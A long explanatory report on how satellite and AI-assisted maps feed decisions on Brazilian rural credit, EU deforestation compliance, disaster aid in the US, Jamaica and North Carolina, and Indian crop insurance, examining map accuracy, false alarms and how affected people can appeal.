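INPE reports an overall accuracy of 94.3% for its Cerrado maps, compared with 98.8% for the Amazon. Testers at the Federal University of Goiás produced both figures, which makes them more credible than if INPE had tested its own maps. But they tested the 2022 maps, and in 2024 INPE switched its main source in both regions from 30-metre Landsat images to sharper ones from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Sharper images should improve the maps, and AI might too, but a bank that refuses a loan over a clearing mapped in 2025 cannot rely on a test of the earlier process.

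### A boundary drawn 40 metres off

Officials have analysed only 7.2% of the CAR's self-declared entries, according to *Nota Técnica CNA Nº 09/2026* (Goulart, Rios and Ananias, 2026). CNA is the Confederation of Agriculture and Livestock of Brazil, the country's main farm lobby.

Suppose an Amazon farm shares a straight 2-kilometre boundary with a neighbour who has cleared the forest right up to it. The farm's owner has cut nothing, but drew the boundary in the CAR 40 metres too far out, which is not much more than the width of one Landsat pixel. The overlay then places a 40-metre-wide strip of the neighbour's clearing on the owner's farm. The strip covers 8 hectares, which is above the 6.25-hectare limit, so the farm goes on the list.

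In the other biomes, a much shorter boundary is enough:

| Biome | Limit | Length of boundary at which a 40-metre error reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.25 ha | 1,563 m |
| Cerrado, Pantanal | 5 ha | 1,250 m |
| Atlantic Forest, Caatinga, Pampa | 2 ha | 500 m |

INPE allows for this kind of error. Its staff draw a 60-metre margin (two Landsat pixels) just inside the farm boundary. If a clearing lies mostly outside the farm and its overlap stays within the margin, they treat the overlap as a mismatch between two maps. Almeida and colleagues write that nobody should use such an overlap to justify an inspection, an embargo or a refusal of credit. The whole 8-hectare strip falls within the margin, so under INPE's method it would not count against the owner. The environment ministry, however, describes its own method as a "simple intersection" of the two maps, with no relevant changes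 to either, and under that method the owner cannot get a loan.

An appeal might not help either. The ministry refers anyone who disputes a Prodes polygon to INPE, but INPE's reviewers do not examine overlaps within the margin, because they already regard them as acceptable. They would also have nothing to correct, since the polygon shows a real clearing. The mistake is in the CAR, so the owner would have to correct the boundary there or pay for a technical report to show the bank. The ministry initially planned to update its copy of the CAR every 15 days, so a correction could take effect quickly. But a dishonest owner can also redraw a farm to leave out a real clearing, and that may go unnoticed because so few CAR entries have been analysed.

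If the ministry applied INPE's margin, it would miss some real clearing. A farmer could extend a neighbour's large clearing 60 metres across the boundary and stay within the margin. Along a 2-kilometre boundary, that would be up to 12 hectares. The ministry could miss less by having someone check the long strips, as INPE's staff already do with overlaps that extend beyond the margin.

### What the bank can settle and what INPE can settle

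The farmer has to show the bank that the clearing was lawful, is being put right, or did not happen after the cut-off date. *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT* (Wisentainer, 2026), an investigation by the news organisation Repórter Brasil, lists the accepted documents as a clearing permit, a plan to restore or regularise the land, or a technical report. The May resolution also accepts a commitment signed with the state environmental agency. A farmer who cleared illegally can therefore still borrow after agreeing to bring the farm into compliance. The resolution accepts some older kinds of permit only if they were issued before 15 March 2026.

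INPE decides only whether the map matches the satellite image. The farmer registers online, gives the farm's CAR number and the 36-character code of each disputed polygon, and can attach photographs or a report. INPE replies within 60 days and enters any correction by the next release of the map. A permit makes no difference at this stage, because Prodes records both lawful and unlawful clearing. Regrowth makes no difference either, because a polygon that was correct for its year stays on the map permanently.

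A farmer with a valid permit who writes to INPE may wait two months for a reply that changes nothing. A farmer whose orchard INPE has mapped as a forest clearing may persuade the bank with a technical report, but the same polygon will come up again at the next loan unless INPE corrects it. That farmer needs both the report and the correction, and 60 days is a long time to wait when the planting season is about to begin. André Nassar of Abiove, the association of Brazil's soy processors, complains in the title of an article that monitoring is efficient but regularisation is slow (*Paradoxo do Prodes, eficiência no monitoramento, lentidão na regularização*, Nassar 2026).

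### Orchards, fallow land and eucalyptus

CNA reports that farmers lost access to credit and crop insurance over clearings that never happened. One had removed an old fruit orchard, and others had prepared fallow land for planting or replaced eucalyptus with coffee. The agribusiness consultancy DATAGRO reports that Pedro Lupion, president of the farm caucus in Congress, described a persimmon orchard whose owner had to cut and replant the trees.

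CNA does not say how many such cases there are or where they happened. They are plausible, though, and INPE's mapping method suggests how they could arise. Before interpreters look for new clearings, they mask all the land that earlier maps show as cleared, and the software prevents them from drawing a new polygon there. An orchard on land cleared in 1980 should lie under the mask. If it doesn't, an earlier interpreter probably mistook the orchard for native vegetation. Nobody notices this false negative until years later, when the farmer cuts the old trees and the map wrongly records a new clearing.

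When INPE's interpreters recognise an old clearing that they had missed, they record it as a "residue". Almeida and colleagues advise against using residues to judge farms because the dates of clearing are uncertain. This safeguard works only if the interpreter recognises that the land was already in use, which is hard when a mature orchard or a eucalyptus stand looks like forest.

The accuracy tests offer some support for CNA's concern. In the Atlantic Forest, where orchards and coffee are common, the 2023 map scored 99% when testers checked only whether it distinguished recent clearing from natural vegetation. The score fell to 88% when they included older clearings, where errors include mistaking an old orchard for forest. INPE concludes that accuracy exceeded 94% in every case it analysed, which does not fit its own figure of 88%.

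The term "false positive" also confuses the dispute. In DATAGRO's account of the caucus meeting, it seems to include real clearings that may have been legal. INPE cannot correct those because its map shows them accurately. Searching the permit databases would remove many of them from the bank's list, but resolving the orchard cases would require a better map of old farmland.

CNA published its note on 1 April, the day the check took effect, but the refusals it describes happened in the months before. Some banks and insurers must therefore have been acting on maps of land clearing before they were required to, and they may have continued after the check was postponed in May.

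### What 683 complaints can show

INPE also tells its critics that people had contested only 683 polygons by 2024, of which it removed 17. These low numbers don't show that the map is accurate, because complaints are not a reliable measure of error.

If the 1.5% rate of false clearings that IBAMA cites for Mato Grosso applied to the whole map, about 97,500 of its 6.5 million polygons would be false, and INPE's reviews would have removed one in every 5,700 of them. Even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, there would still be almost a thousand false polygons.

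INPE changed the record in response to about three in four complaints, and this rate is more useful than the number of complaints. The rate would be much lower for polygons picked at random, because people who complain usually have a reason. Still, such a high correction rate is a poor basis for telling a farmer that the map is almost certainly right.

The most common change was a new date, which matters because the credit check has a cut-off date of 31 July 2019. Prodes shows only that a clearing happened between two images, and INPE advises users to go by the date of the later one. Suppose the satellite images of a farm date from 10 June 2019 and July 2020, and the farmer cleared ten hectares on 1 July 2019. The clearing took place before the cut-off, but the map dates it to 2020. Neither the interpreter nor the farmer has done anything wrong, but to get the loan, the farmer would have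 to find another image from July 2019 that shows the land already bare.

INPE's count ends in 2024, before most farmers had a loan at stake. A fair test would take requests from farms on the ministry's list and measure what share INPE upheld and how many days each farmer waited. The large farms that come under the check in January 2027 will provide the first good sample, if INPE publishes the results.

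### The Supreme Court case

CNA asked the Supreme Court on 15 April 2026 to suspend the check. According to DATAGRO, CNA argues that the council presumes farmers guilty and that they lose the credit before they can show that they complied with the law. The court sent the case to Justice Gilmar Mendes. There is no sign of a ruling, and the postponement in May made a ruling less urgent.

The comparison with a criminal penalty seems exaggerated. Lenders routinely ask applicants for documents, and a government that subsidises loans can reasonably ask whether the borrower cleared land illegally. CNA also argues that under the Forest Code only an embargo can restrict credit. Ministério da Fazenda cites other laws, including the rural credit law of 1965, which makes soil conservation one of the aims of farm lending. The court would have to decide whether such general aims can justify a specific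 bar on loans.

CNA has a stronger case when it complains that banks have no deadline for examining a farmer's documents. A farmer who sends a valid permit in August and gets approval in December has still lost the season. CNA fairly calls this a reversal of the burden of proof. The burden is light for a farmer who already has a permit but heavier for one who has to commission a report on an orchard's history.

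Delay can also do harm. Wisentainer reports that in 2026 farms in Mato Grosso with records of illegal clearing received subsidised credit that the check might have blocked. The finance ministry had skipped the usual assessment of the rule's effects, saying the matter was urgent, but the council postponed the rule less than five months later. The council could have used the extra time to require a permit search, INPE's 60-metre margin and a deadline for banks, but the May resolution, which changed the dates and the list of accepted documents, includes none of these.

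CNA would rather end the check than repair it. It supports a bill that would limit the environmental conditions on rural credit to those in the Forest Code. It also supports a proposal in Congress to suspend the council's rules.

### The European Union's test

Regulation (EU) 2023/1115 covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them. A company that puts these goods on the EU market must show that they come from land where nobody has cleared forest since 31 December 2020, and that the producer obeyed local law. It must also collect the coordinates of every plot. Plots above four hectares need an outline, except for cattle, while smaller ones need only a single point.

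The EU has postponed the start of the rules twice. Under a December 2025 amendment, they apply from 30 December 2026 to large and medium-sized companies and from 30 June 2027 to most of the smallest. INPE's guide also gives the December 2026 date.

The regulation defines forest as land of more than half a hectare with trees taller than five metres and a canopy that covers more than 10% of the ground, or trees able to reach those thresholds. It excludes land mainly in agricultural use. The definition differs in several ways from the one behind Brazil's credit check:

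| | Brazil's credit check | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | 31 July 2019 | 31 December 2020 |
| Vegetation covered | All native vegetation | Forest |
| Minimum area | 2 to 6.25 hectares in total, by biome | 0.5 hectares |
| Effect of a clearing permit | The bank can lend | None, if the land was forest |
| Who decides on the farm | The bank | The buyer |

A farmer who cleared forest in 2022 with a valid permit could get the loan but could not sell soya from that land to the EU. A farmer who cleared open savanna in 2022 without a permit would fail the credit check. The EU's definition of forest might not cover that savanna, but a careful buyer should still reject the crop because the clearing broke Brazilian law.

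### Coffee and cocoa under shade trees

Many smallholders grow coffee or cocoa under taller trees. Such a plot can easily have five-metre trees and a 10% canopy, but the regulation does not treat it as forest, because its definition of agricultural plantations includes crops grown under tree cover. This creates the same problem as the Brazilian orchards on a larger scale, since a satellite records the canopy but the legal category depends on how people use the land beneath it.

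The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a global map of 2020 forest cover at 10-metre resolution, made by combining existing satellite maps. Unlike Prodes, the map was produced largely by machine classification. The Commission describes it as an optional aid with no legal force and allows companies to use other sources. A coffee plot's location inside or outside the mapped forest therefore does not by itself determine whether the plot complies with the law.

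How much harm a wrong label does depends on how the buyer checks the plot. A buyer who only lays coffee plots over the 2020 forest map will conclude that an old shaded plot has replaced forest. If the buyer also compares the canopy in 2020 with the canopy today, the same plot will show no change. This second comparison should clear most old coffee gardens, but it may miss coffee planted under the trees of a natural forest in 2023, which can convert the forest to farmland without visibly changing the canopy.

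Recent clearing is rare among established farms, so false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as with the map of destroyed buildings. Suppose a cooperative has 10,000 plots and its members cleared forest on 1% of them after 2020. A screening tool with that map's 90% recall and 5% false-alarm rate would flag 90 plots correctly and 495 incorrectly. A buyer who drops every flagged plot would wrongly turn away more than five farmers for each one who cleared forest.

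The buyer has good reason to reject a suspect plot without investigating it. The regulation forbids a company to sell the goods unless the risk of a breach is negligible, and the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's yearly turnover in the EU. A company that rejects a sound plot loses one small supplier, whereas investigating the plot might mean sending an agronomist to a hillside that produces only a few sacks of coffee.

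### Brazil's map for the EU, and a rejected plot

INPE has made a separate map for this regulation. According to Almeida and colleagues, it combines the clearings Prodes had recorded up to 2020, all identified by human interpreters, with others visible in Sentinel images by 31 December 2020. It includes clearings as small as half a hectare. INPE dated every polygon 31 December 2020 and wants the map used only for exports to the EU.

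Errors on this map hurt farmers who export when an old clearing is missed, whereas errors on the yearly Prodes map hurt farmers seeking loans when a false clearing is recorded. An old clearing protects an exporting farmer because it shows that the land was already in use at the cut-off. If INPE missed a coffee garden planted in 1995, the land appears to have been forest in 2020, and the coffee growing there today looks like the result of recent clearing. Small plots under shade trees are probably the easiest to miss.

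INPE's guide also lists this map among the data its review channel does not cover. A rancher who needs a loan can use the channel to ask INPE to correct a yearly polygon and expect a reply within 60 days, but a coffee grower whose land is missing from the EU map cannot use it.

The regulation does not fill the gap. It lets people with a sufficient interest challenge what national authorities decide or fail to do, but a private buyer's refusal to buy is not an official decision. It also lets anyone report a suspected breach, which helps an environmental group but not a farmer who wants to show there was no breach.

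The smallholder can therefore only try to persuade the buyer. The most useful evidence is a sharp image from before 2021 that shows rows of coffee or a drying yard. Where the canopy hides the crop, old sales receipts, cooperative records or a visit by an agronomist who can judge the age of the bushes may be more convincing. The grower first has to know which map the buyer used and what it showed on the plot, but the regulation does not oblige the buyer to tell a rejected supplier. A cooperative is better placed than a single grower because it can ask for the whole list of rejected plots, check a sample on the ground and show the buyer how many were wrongly flagged.

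## Building damage maps and disaster aid

A farmer can lose a loan or a buyer because of a map of cleared land, but maps of damaged buildings more often help people get aid, such as a rescue crew, a cash payment or a truck to clear the rubble. Errors therefore do the most harm to people whose homes were damaged but not marked as damaged. Nobody sends them a refusal, so they may never learn that a map was involved.

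Rescuers need to know quickly which streets to search first, and an aid organisation choosing areas for cash payments needs a fair picture of each neighbourhood. An agency settling a household's claim must assess that one house correctly. US agencies now assess many such claims without a full visit, but they rely mainly on documents, photographs and answers to questions rather than AI damage maps.

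### From two images to a damage grade

A damage model first has to locate the buildings. Some models detect them in an image from before the disaster, while others use existing outlines, such as those in the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap. The model then compares each building before and after the disaster and assigns it a damage grade. Some models use only the later image, which gives results sooner, but they can mistake a half-built house or an old ruin for fresh damage.

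Many of these models use the Joint Damage Scale, which runs from no damage through minor and major damage to destroyed. Its designers made it for images taken from above, so it relies partly on indirect signs. A house surrounded by floodwater or mud counts as major damage, although the image cannot show whether water got inside. If the water drains away before the satellite passes, a house with soaked floors and ruined wiring may look undamaged. Overhead images also show little of a building's walls, and an earthquake can collapse the ground floor while leaving the roof intact.

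Inspectors on the ground look for different signs of damage from those used to grade buildings from the air. For the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), one key indicator is the height the floodwater reached inside the home, according to *Disaster Assistance* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. There is no established way to convert between inspectors' grades and grades assigned from the air.

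### The same buildings seen by satellite and by drone

Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, tested how much a building's damage grade depends on the image. They studied 15,814 buildings that both satellites and drones had photographed after the US hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. About 90% were from Ian. Each pixel covered 2 to 5 centimetres in the drone images and 30 to 80 centimetres in the satellite images.

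People assigned all the labels. The drone labels came from an earlier dataset. For the satellite labels, 83 annotators from two high schools labeled 33,434 views of the same buildings without seeing the drone images. Reviewers checked their work, and a committee of the researchers then changed about 24% of the labels.

Satellite and drone labels disagreed for at least 29% of the buildings. Many buildings appeared in several satellite images, and the 29% assumes that the best-matching one is always used. With the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight, the figure was 32%. The satellite labels mostly showed less damage:

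| Grade | Typical signs | Satellite labels compared with drone labels |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | No flooding, no structural or roof damage | More buildings (a gap of 21–22%) |
| Minor damage | Missing tiles, a slightly damaged roof, some water around the building | Fewer buildings (a gap of 39–45%) |
| Major damage | Wall or roof partly collapsed, or water or mud all around | Less than half as many |
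| Destroyed | Collapsed, submerged or gone | No significant difference |

When drone images showed major damage to a building, satellite labellers were 2.38 times as likely to choose one of the two lower grades as to choose major damage. An aid programme that used satellite images and paid only for major damage or worse would therefore miss most of the partly collapsed houses that would have qualified on drone images.

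Without ground inspections, the researchers could not establish which label was right. The drone's sharper image is probably better for assessing roofs, but flooding inside buildings is just as hard to see in it. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people mislabelled houses in drone images of Lake Charles, Louisiana, and repairable homes were demolished as a result, according to a National Academies study that Manzini and colleagues cite. The agencies involved then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

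Part of the 29% could come from the labellers rather than the images. To test this, the researchers compared labels from different satellite images of the same building and found that only 7.4% disagreed. However, the committee had reviewed all the satellite views of a building together, which would tend to make their labels agree and so weakens the test. Still, the satellite labels mainly missed the kind of damage that a blurrier image would hide, and they matched the drone labels on the number of destroyed buildings. Differences in image quality are therefore the most likely explanation for much of the gap.

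### What the disagreement does to a model's score

Manzini and colleagues found 11 public datasets for training models to assess damage from aerial or satellite images, and people had labelled all of them from images alone. Developers usually train a model on such labels and test it on other labels from the same source, so even a perfect score would not show that the model agrees with an inspector.

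Suppose a model matches the satellite labels for 90% of buildings, and the satellite labels match the drone labels for 68%. The model could then agree with the drone labels on anything from 58% to 78% of buildings. If its developers raised its agreement with the satellite labels to 95%, that range would narrow to between 63% and 73%. The model would score better against the satellite labels, but its agreement with the drone labels could have fallen.

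A satellite model trained on drone labels would learn to predict more damage than the satellite image can support, because the labels would include damage that the image does not show.

Manzini and colleagues make four recommendations. Developers should test a system against labels that suit its intended use, and they should design it for the people who will act on its output. The system should give a calibrated range of possible grades for a building instead of a single grade. Finally, decision-makers should be told that a grade from the air may differ from an inspector's.

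A range of grades is awkward for a programme with a strict cut-off, because a house graded "minor to major" could fall on either side of it. But the range would help the programme choose which houses to visit.

Comparisons with ground inspections are still scarce. The largest that Manzini and colleagues found covered 830 buildings after a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi. It tested only whether the model could tell damaged buildings from undamaged ones. The model's average precision (a summary of its precision over many thresholds) was 0.81 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers converted the inspectors' grades. In *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini and Gottron describe a comparison of drone data with FEMA's ground assessments after Ian, which should help show whether the drone labels were the better ones.

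### Maps for rescuers and relief planners

Emergency managers in Florida and Pennsylvania used CLARKE, a drone-based damage model, during the 2024 storms Debby and Helene. It grades buildings and roads in under ten minutes and runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. Manzini and Gottron report that this work used to take specialists days. The output shows managers where the affected areas are and helps them decide where to send people and supplies.

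If a map wrongly marks a building as damaged, rescuers usually just make an unnecessary detour. Missing a damaged building is more dangerous, especially if crews assume that nobody on an unmarked street needs help.

The UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) maps much larger areas for humanitarian agencies. Its analysts traditionally compared images by hand, and after a large disaster they could not cover everything in time. Since late 2025 they have also used a tool called DISHA. An initiative led by UN Global Pulse, the UN's innovation lab, developed the tool with Google Research. UN Global Pulse reports that it has been activated 11 times in nine countries, for earthquakes, floods, cyclones and what it calls complex emergencies.

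Bromley, Jauer and Matias, who work for UNOSAT, the UN and Google, describe how people and software make these maps together. One model outlines the buildings, and another makes a rough map of likely damage using only the image taken after the disaster. Analysts then compare before and after images for a sample of buildings and label the damage. A third model, called SKAI, is retrained on these labels for that particular disaster and classifies the remaining buildings. An analyst reviews and corrects the map before UNOSAT releases it.

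Retraining is optional in the current version of the tool. Skipping it saves time but may be risky. *Robust Building Damage Detection in Cross-Disaster Settings Using Domain Adaptation* reports that a different damage model failed entirely to detect damage in a new disaster unless researchers first adapted it with labelled examples. Even then, it scored only 0.56 out of 1 across four damage grades, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

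UNOSAT tested the first version of DISHA on nine past disasters. On average, it let analysts cover seven times the area and cut the time for a first rough assessment to under a day, a sixth of what it had been. The results for single buildings were more modest. SKAI reached an accuracy of 0.75 or more when analysts gave it a large, balanced sample of damaged and undamaged buildings. The best models needed at least 500 examples of each, and a small island or a group of villages may not have that many damaged buildings.

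An accuracy of 0.75 is too low to settle a claim. If one in ten buildings in a district was damaged, and a model misclassified a quarter of the damaged buildings and a quarter of the intact ones, three out of four buildings it flagged as damaged would be intact.

DISHA's largest published example is from Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. The tool gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings over 3,776 square kilometres. UNOSAT compared the results with maps made by hand and found a similarity of 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 is an exact match.

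Planners can use this score, called r², to see whether the two maps place heavy damage in the same districts, but not whether they mark the same houses. If it is an ordinary squared correlation, as UN Global Pulse's description suggests, the score would be 1 even if one map showed twice as many damaged buildings as the other in every district. The handmade maps also came from satellite images, so the analysts and the model could have missed the same flooded interiors.

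Human review of a map this size must also have limits. Checking 385,000 buildings at five seconds each would take one person about 535 hours, so analysts presumably checked samples and areas that looked wrong. Bromley and colleagues presented restricting the tool to UNOSAT's experts as a safeguard. UN Global Pulse now invites other UN humanitarian teams to request access and has simplified the interface for analysts without data science expertise, so more of the reviewers may have less practice at spotting a bad map.

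The UN Development Programme used the Melissa maps to estimate the amount and location of debris, about 4.8 million tonnes in all, and Jamaica's prime minister cited the analysis in a briefing to parliament. This is a good use for the maps because planning the clearance requires totals for each area, and much of the debris comes from destroyed buildings. In the hurricane audit, satellite and drone labels agreed best on the "destroyed" grade.

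SKAI mainly detects severe damage and destruction, so a family's leaking roof may not appear on the map. Public damage figures can also be hard to interpret because they depend on which levels of damage are counted. Direct Relief's *Using Technology to Measure Power Outages, Critical Infrastructure Damage After Hurricane Melissa* (2025) gives an AI-assisted estimate that as many as 76% of buildings in storm-hit parts of Jamaica were damaged. That percentage would probably be much lower if it covered only destroyed buildings.

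### Choosing where to offer cash

The charity GiveDirectly, which gives people money without conditions, has used damage maps to choose where to offer it. After hurricanes struck Puerto Rico and Florida in 2022, people labelled about 500 buildings in aerial photographs as damaged or undamaged, and SKAI then predicted damage for hundreds of thousands more. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped 6x our disaster response speed* (2023) describes how staff combined these predictions with poverty data for each census block group, which usually has 600 to 3,000 residents.

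People in the chosen areas who used an app for managing food stamps received an alert offering them $700. Enrolling took about three minutes and required no proof that their homes were damaged. GiveDirectly paid 4,748 households within weeks. Its earlier programme, which enrolled people in person after the 2017 hurricanes, had taken seven months to reach 6,363.

The map relieved people inside the chosen areas of the burden of proof. A false positive did little harm, since the money still went to a low-income household in a poor area. People outside those areas received no alert, so even those whose homes had collapsed had no decision to appeal.

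Adding up predictions over a block group does not remove systematic errors. The labellers in 2022 looked for visible signs such as stripped roof shingles and debris, so a whole neighbourhood with flooded rooms but intact roofs could look undamaged.

GiveDirectly again selected areas after Hurricane Helene in 2024. Dustin Palmer, who runs its US programmes, told CBS News that the organisation overlays images of flooding and roof damage with poverty data. *Cash as Recovery* (Hamilton, Stith and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the programme in western North Carolina. From October to December 2024, 1,462 households received $1,000 each. To qualify, they had to use the app and live in a block group that GiveDirectly had classified as "high damage". Most of these areas were in Buncombe County, which includes Asheville.

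In June 2025 GiveDirectly paid $2,200 each to another 639 households, this time targeting five rural counties. To give heavily affected rural areas fairer access, it let app users there qualify by county, without a damage test for their block group.

It is unclear whether the damage map caused the imbalance. Hamilton and colleagues ranked the state's counties by poverty, power cuts and landslides, and Buncombe was among the three most in need. The local United Way was also one of the main funders of the first round, which may have influenced where the money went. But Yancey County was in the top three too, and GiveDirectly did not target it until the second round, about nine months after the storm.

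Many of the barriers were unrelated to the map. Some homes had no power for up to 45 days, and phone and internet service was unreliable for weeks, which made it hard to enrol through an app. Several recipients said they had first thought the offer was a scam. GiveDirectly acknowledges that its 2022 programme also left out people without smartphones, as well as undocumented migrants, who do not use the app because they are ineligible for most government benefits.

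In Jamaica, GiveDirectly used SKAI's damage maps and information on poverty and access to other aid to help choose seven communities in St Elizabeth parish. More than 2,500 families received about $650 each, starting 14 days after Hurricane Melissa struck. The charity later surveyed over 1,000 recipients, and most said they knew someone they believed was eligible but who had received nothing. The most common reasons were problems with documents, older people's limited access to phones, and sign-up links that expired before people heard about the programme or trusted it, according to GiveDirectly's *How we got $650 to 2,500+ families 14 days after Jamaica's storm* (2026).

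Map errors are not among those reasons, but this survey was unlikely to reveal them. Recipients lived in the communities that GiveDirectly had selected and would mostly know about neighbours there. Finding badly damaged places that the map missed would require surveying households in communities that GiveDirectly did not select, just as an accuracy test has to include unflagged buildings.

### Disaster loans without a site visit

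The US Small Business Administration (SBA) makes disaster loans to businesses, homeowners and renters, including up to $500,000 to repair or replace a main home. In 2023 it stopped requiring inspectors to visit damaged properties. An automated process now checks applicants' reported losses, and staff review an application by hand if the process finds discrepancies. They can use the applicant's documents and third-party data, and adjust the claimed loss at their discretion.

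SBA Office of Inspector General's *SBA's Desktop Loss Verification Process* (2026), a review published in February, describes the process only as automated and mentions neither AI nor satellite or aerial images. The review is therefore not evidence about how well damage models work, though the process could easily be mistaken for AI damage mapping.

The review shows that a remote decision can rest on little evidence. Inspectors examined 28 loans that staff had approved by hand in the 2025 fiscal year. Twelve of the files had no photographs of the damage, and only one contained a contractor's estimate, an insurance report or repair receipts. Staff often gave little support for their conclusions in their comments, and they had no specific guidance on what documents to obtain.

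The inspector general had found similar problems after the 2017 hurricanes. The SBA corrected them, then lost the corrections when it moved to a new computer system. It chose not to respond formally to the latest findings.

The inspectors were mainly looking for loans that the SBA should not have made. Their small sample contained only approved loans, so it cannot show how often the agency wrongly refused people or reduced their claims. A file with few records could also hurt those applicants, because they would have little information to use to dispute the decision.

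### How FEMA uses images and inspections

FEMA uses machine learning to analyze images of disaster areas. The Department of Homeland Security includes FEMA's geospatial damage assessments in its inventory of AI uses, according to Potomac Officers Club's *New Artificial Intelligence Technologies Join DHS Use Case Inventory*. FEMA wants to understand the full extent of a disaster within 72 hours, and according to its *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs* (2025), the assessments are meant to provide initial awareness of the situation and speed up recovery planning. FEMA has also mentioned grant decisions when describing its imaging technology, as GovCIO Media's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA's Disaster Response* reports, so the maps may have some indirect effect on awards.

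FEMA normally relies on an inspection to decide a household's claim. During the pandemic, inspectors worked remotely, by phone or video or from documents. From June 2021 they visited homes but stayed outside and asked the applicant about the interior. Applicants can report damage that isn't visible from outside, such as a flooded bedroom, but the result then depends on how well they describe it.

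In 2020, FEMA stopped listing each damaged item. Inspectors instead estimated an overall damage level from a few indicators, and the agency based awards partly on what earlier inspections had most often found. GAO calculated that average awards were 35% lower under this method. The disasters before and after the change were different, so the drop does not prove that FEMA underestimated the damage. But the agency had not checked whether the new method was accurate.

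For a time, FEMA did not inspect damage that applicants rated as minor unless they asked for an inspection. GAO found that 43% of applicants who chose "minor" had damage that qualified for aid. FEMA dropped the practice in September 2021 but kept the option of bringing it back.

### Letters and appeals

Applicants learn the result mainly from a letter, though they can also follow their case online. In 2024 some letters that only asked for insurance papers began with "assistance not approved" in bold and said "no decision" further down. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* reports that some people took these requests for refusals. In 2025 FEMA rewrote the letters to explain more clearly why it could not approve the application and which documents it needed.

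A FEMA fact sheet (2024) lists common reasons for a "not approved" letter, including missing information, insurance that already covers the loss, and losses that FEMA cannot verify. None of these reasons refers to an image or a model. That matters little while inspections settle claims, but if FEMA came to rely on damage maps, an applicant told that a loss could not be verified would need to know which image the agency had used, when it was taken and what grade the house had received. Otherwise, the applicant might send in a repair bill when the problem was that the image showed only an intact roof.

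An applicant can appeal within 60 days of the date of the letter. FEMA (2024) accepts receipts, bills, repair estimates, property deeds and any other information that supports the case. Bills and estimates must include the business's contact details so FEMA can confirm them.

Few people appeal. Florida Realtors (2025) puts the share at under 5% of applicants, and The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reports that about 3% contest a rejection. According to GAO's figures, roughly 700,000 of 1.5 million applications after Helene had brought no housing or other aid by September 2025. If 3% of those applicants appealed, that would be about 21,000 people. Many of the 700,000 were probably ineligible, for example because insurance covered their losses. But as with the complaints about Prodes, a low number of appeals does not show that the unappealed decisions were right.

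Kim Schmadeke of Cedar Rapids, Iowa, applied to FEMA for aid after a windstorm tore apart her trailer in August 2020. FEMA refused her first application with little explanation. After several appeals, it awarded her $3,396 for damage that contractors said would cost at least $14,000 to repair.

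## Satellite estimates of harvests and crop insurance in India

India's national crop insurance scheme usually pays by area, whereas FEMA assesses each home separately. When a village's average wheat harvest falls below a set level, the insurer pays every insured wheat grower there at the same rate, including those who had a good year. A satellite estimate of that average can therefore settle the claims of a whole village.

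The crop insurance scheme, Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), began in 2016. The federal and state governments subsidise the premiums, and insurance companies pay the claims. According to the government's Press Information Bureau (2026), insurers had paid more than 2.06 trillion rupees on 263 million applications by the 2025–26 winter season, or about 7,800 rupees per paid application.

### From sample plots to a payment

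Officials traditionally measure the harvest with crop-cutting experiments. They choose fields at random, mark out a small plot in each, and cut and weigh the crop. The Department of Agriculture & Farmers Welfare's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY) Operational Guidelines 2023* (2023) require at least four sample plots per crop in each village or village council area, the usual insurance unit for major crops.

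The insurer compares the result with a threshold yield. This is the average of the best five of the past seven years, multiplied by 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the level of cover the state has chosen. If the actual yield is lower, the payment is:

(threshold yield − actual yield) ÷ threshold yield × sum insured

In the guidelines' own wheat example, the best five years average 3,760 kilograms per hectare, so the threshold at 80% cover is 3,008 kilograms.

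### How a satellite estimates a harvest

Four plots are a small sample and the work is slow, so since the 2023 monsoon season the government has blended the sample results with estimates from satellite data and models, under a programme called YES-TECH. The Mahalanobis National Crop Forecast Centre's manual, *Yield Estimation System Based on Technology (YES-TECH) under PMFBY* (2023), sets out the rules for the models. Its January 2023 version covers rice and wheat. The government also ran pilots for soybean, cotton and several other crops, according to an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. Madhya Pradesh has used YES-TECH for soybean since 2023.

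The first step is to map where the crop grows, using software to classify radar and optical images and checking the results against field observations. The manual requires precision above 90% and recall of at least 80%. The stricter limit on false positives makes sense because scrub mapped as rice distorts the village's average yield, while missing a rice field reduces the sample size.

A model then estimates the yield. States can choose among five approaches, and must announce their choice before the season starts. Mahaur and Khurana (2026), in *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh*, a report from the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, list which states use which:

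| Approach | How it estimates the harvest | States |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-physical | From the sunlight the crop absorbs | Andhra Pradesh, Haryana, Tamil Nadu (monsoon), Madhya Pradesh (winter) |
| AI | From patterns in past yields, images, weather and soil | Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh (monsoon) |
| Crop simulation | By simulating daily plant growth | Maharashtra, Karnataka, Tamil Nadu (winter) |
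| Crop health index | Indirectly, from a score based on greenness, moisture and rain | Odisha, West Bengal (in its own insurance scheme) |
| Combined | By merging several models | Assam |

The satellite yield estimates for many farmers involve no AI. They come from a semi-physical model, which uses the greenness of leaves to estimate how much sunlight they absorb, converts that light into plant growth, and lowers the result for drought and unsuitable temperatures. The model then multiplies the total plant weight by the harvest index, the share of that weight that is grain. Satellites can't measure this share, so under the manual technicians calculate it from crop-cutting plots.

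AI models learn from past yields, and the manual warns that they need plenty of examples of low and high yields as well as ordinary ones. Farmers most need accurate estimates after bad harvests, because those lead to claims, but a model trained on few bad harvests is likely to be least accurate for them.

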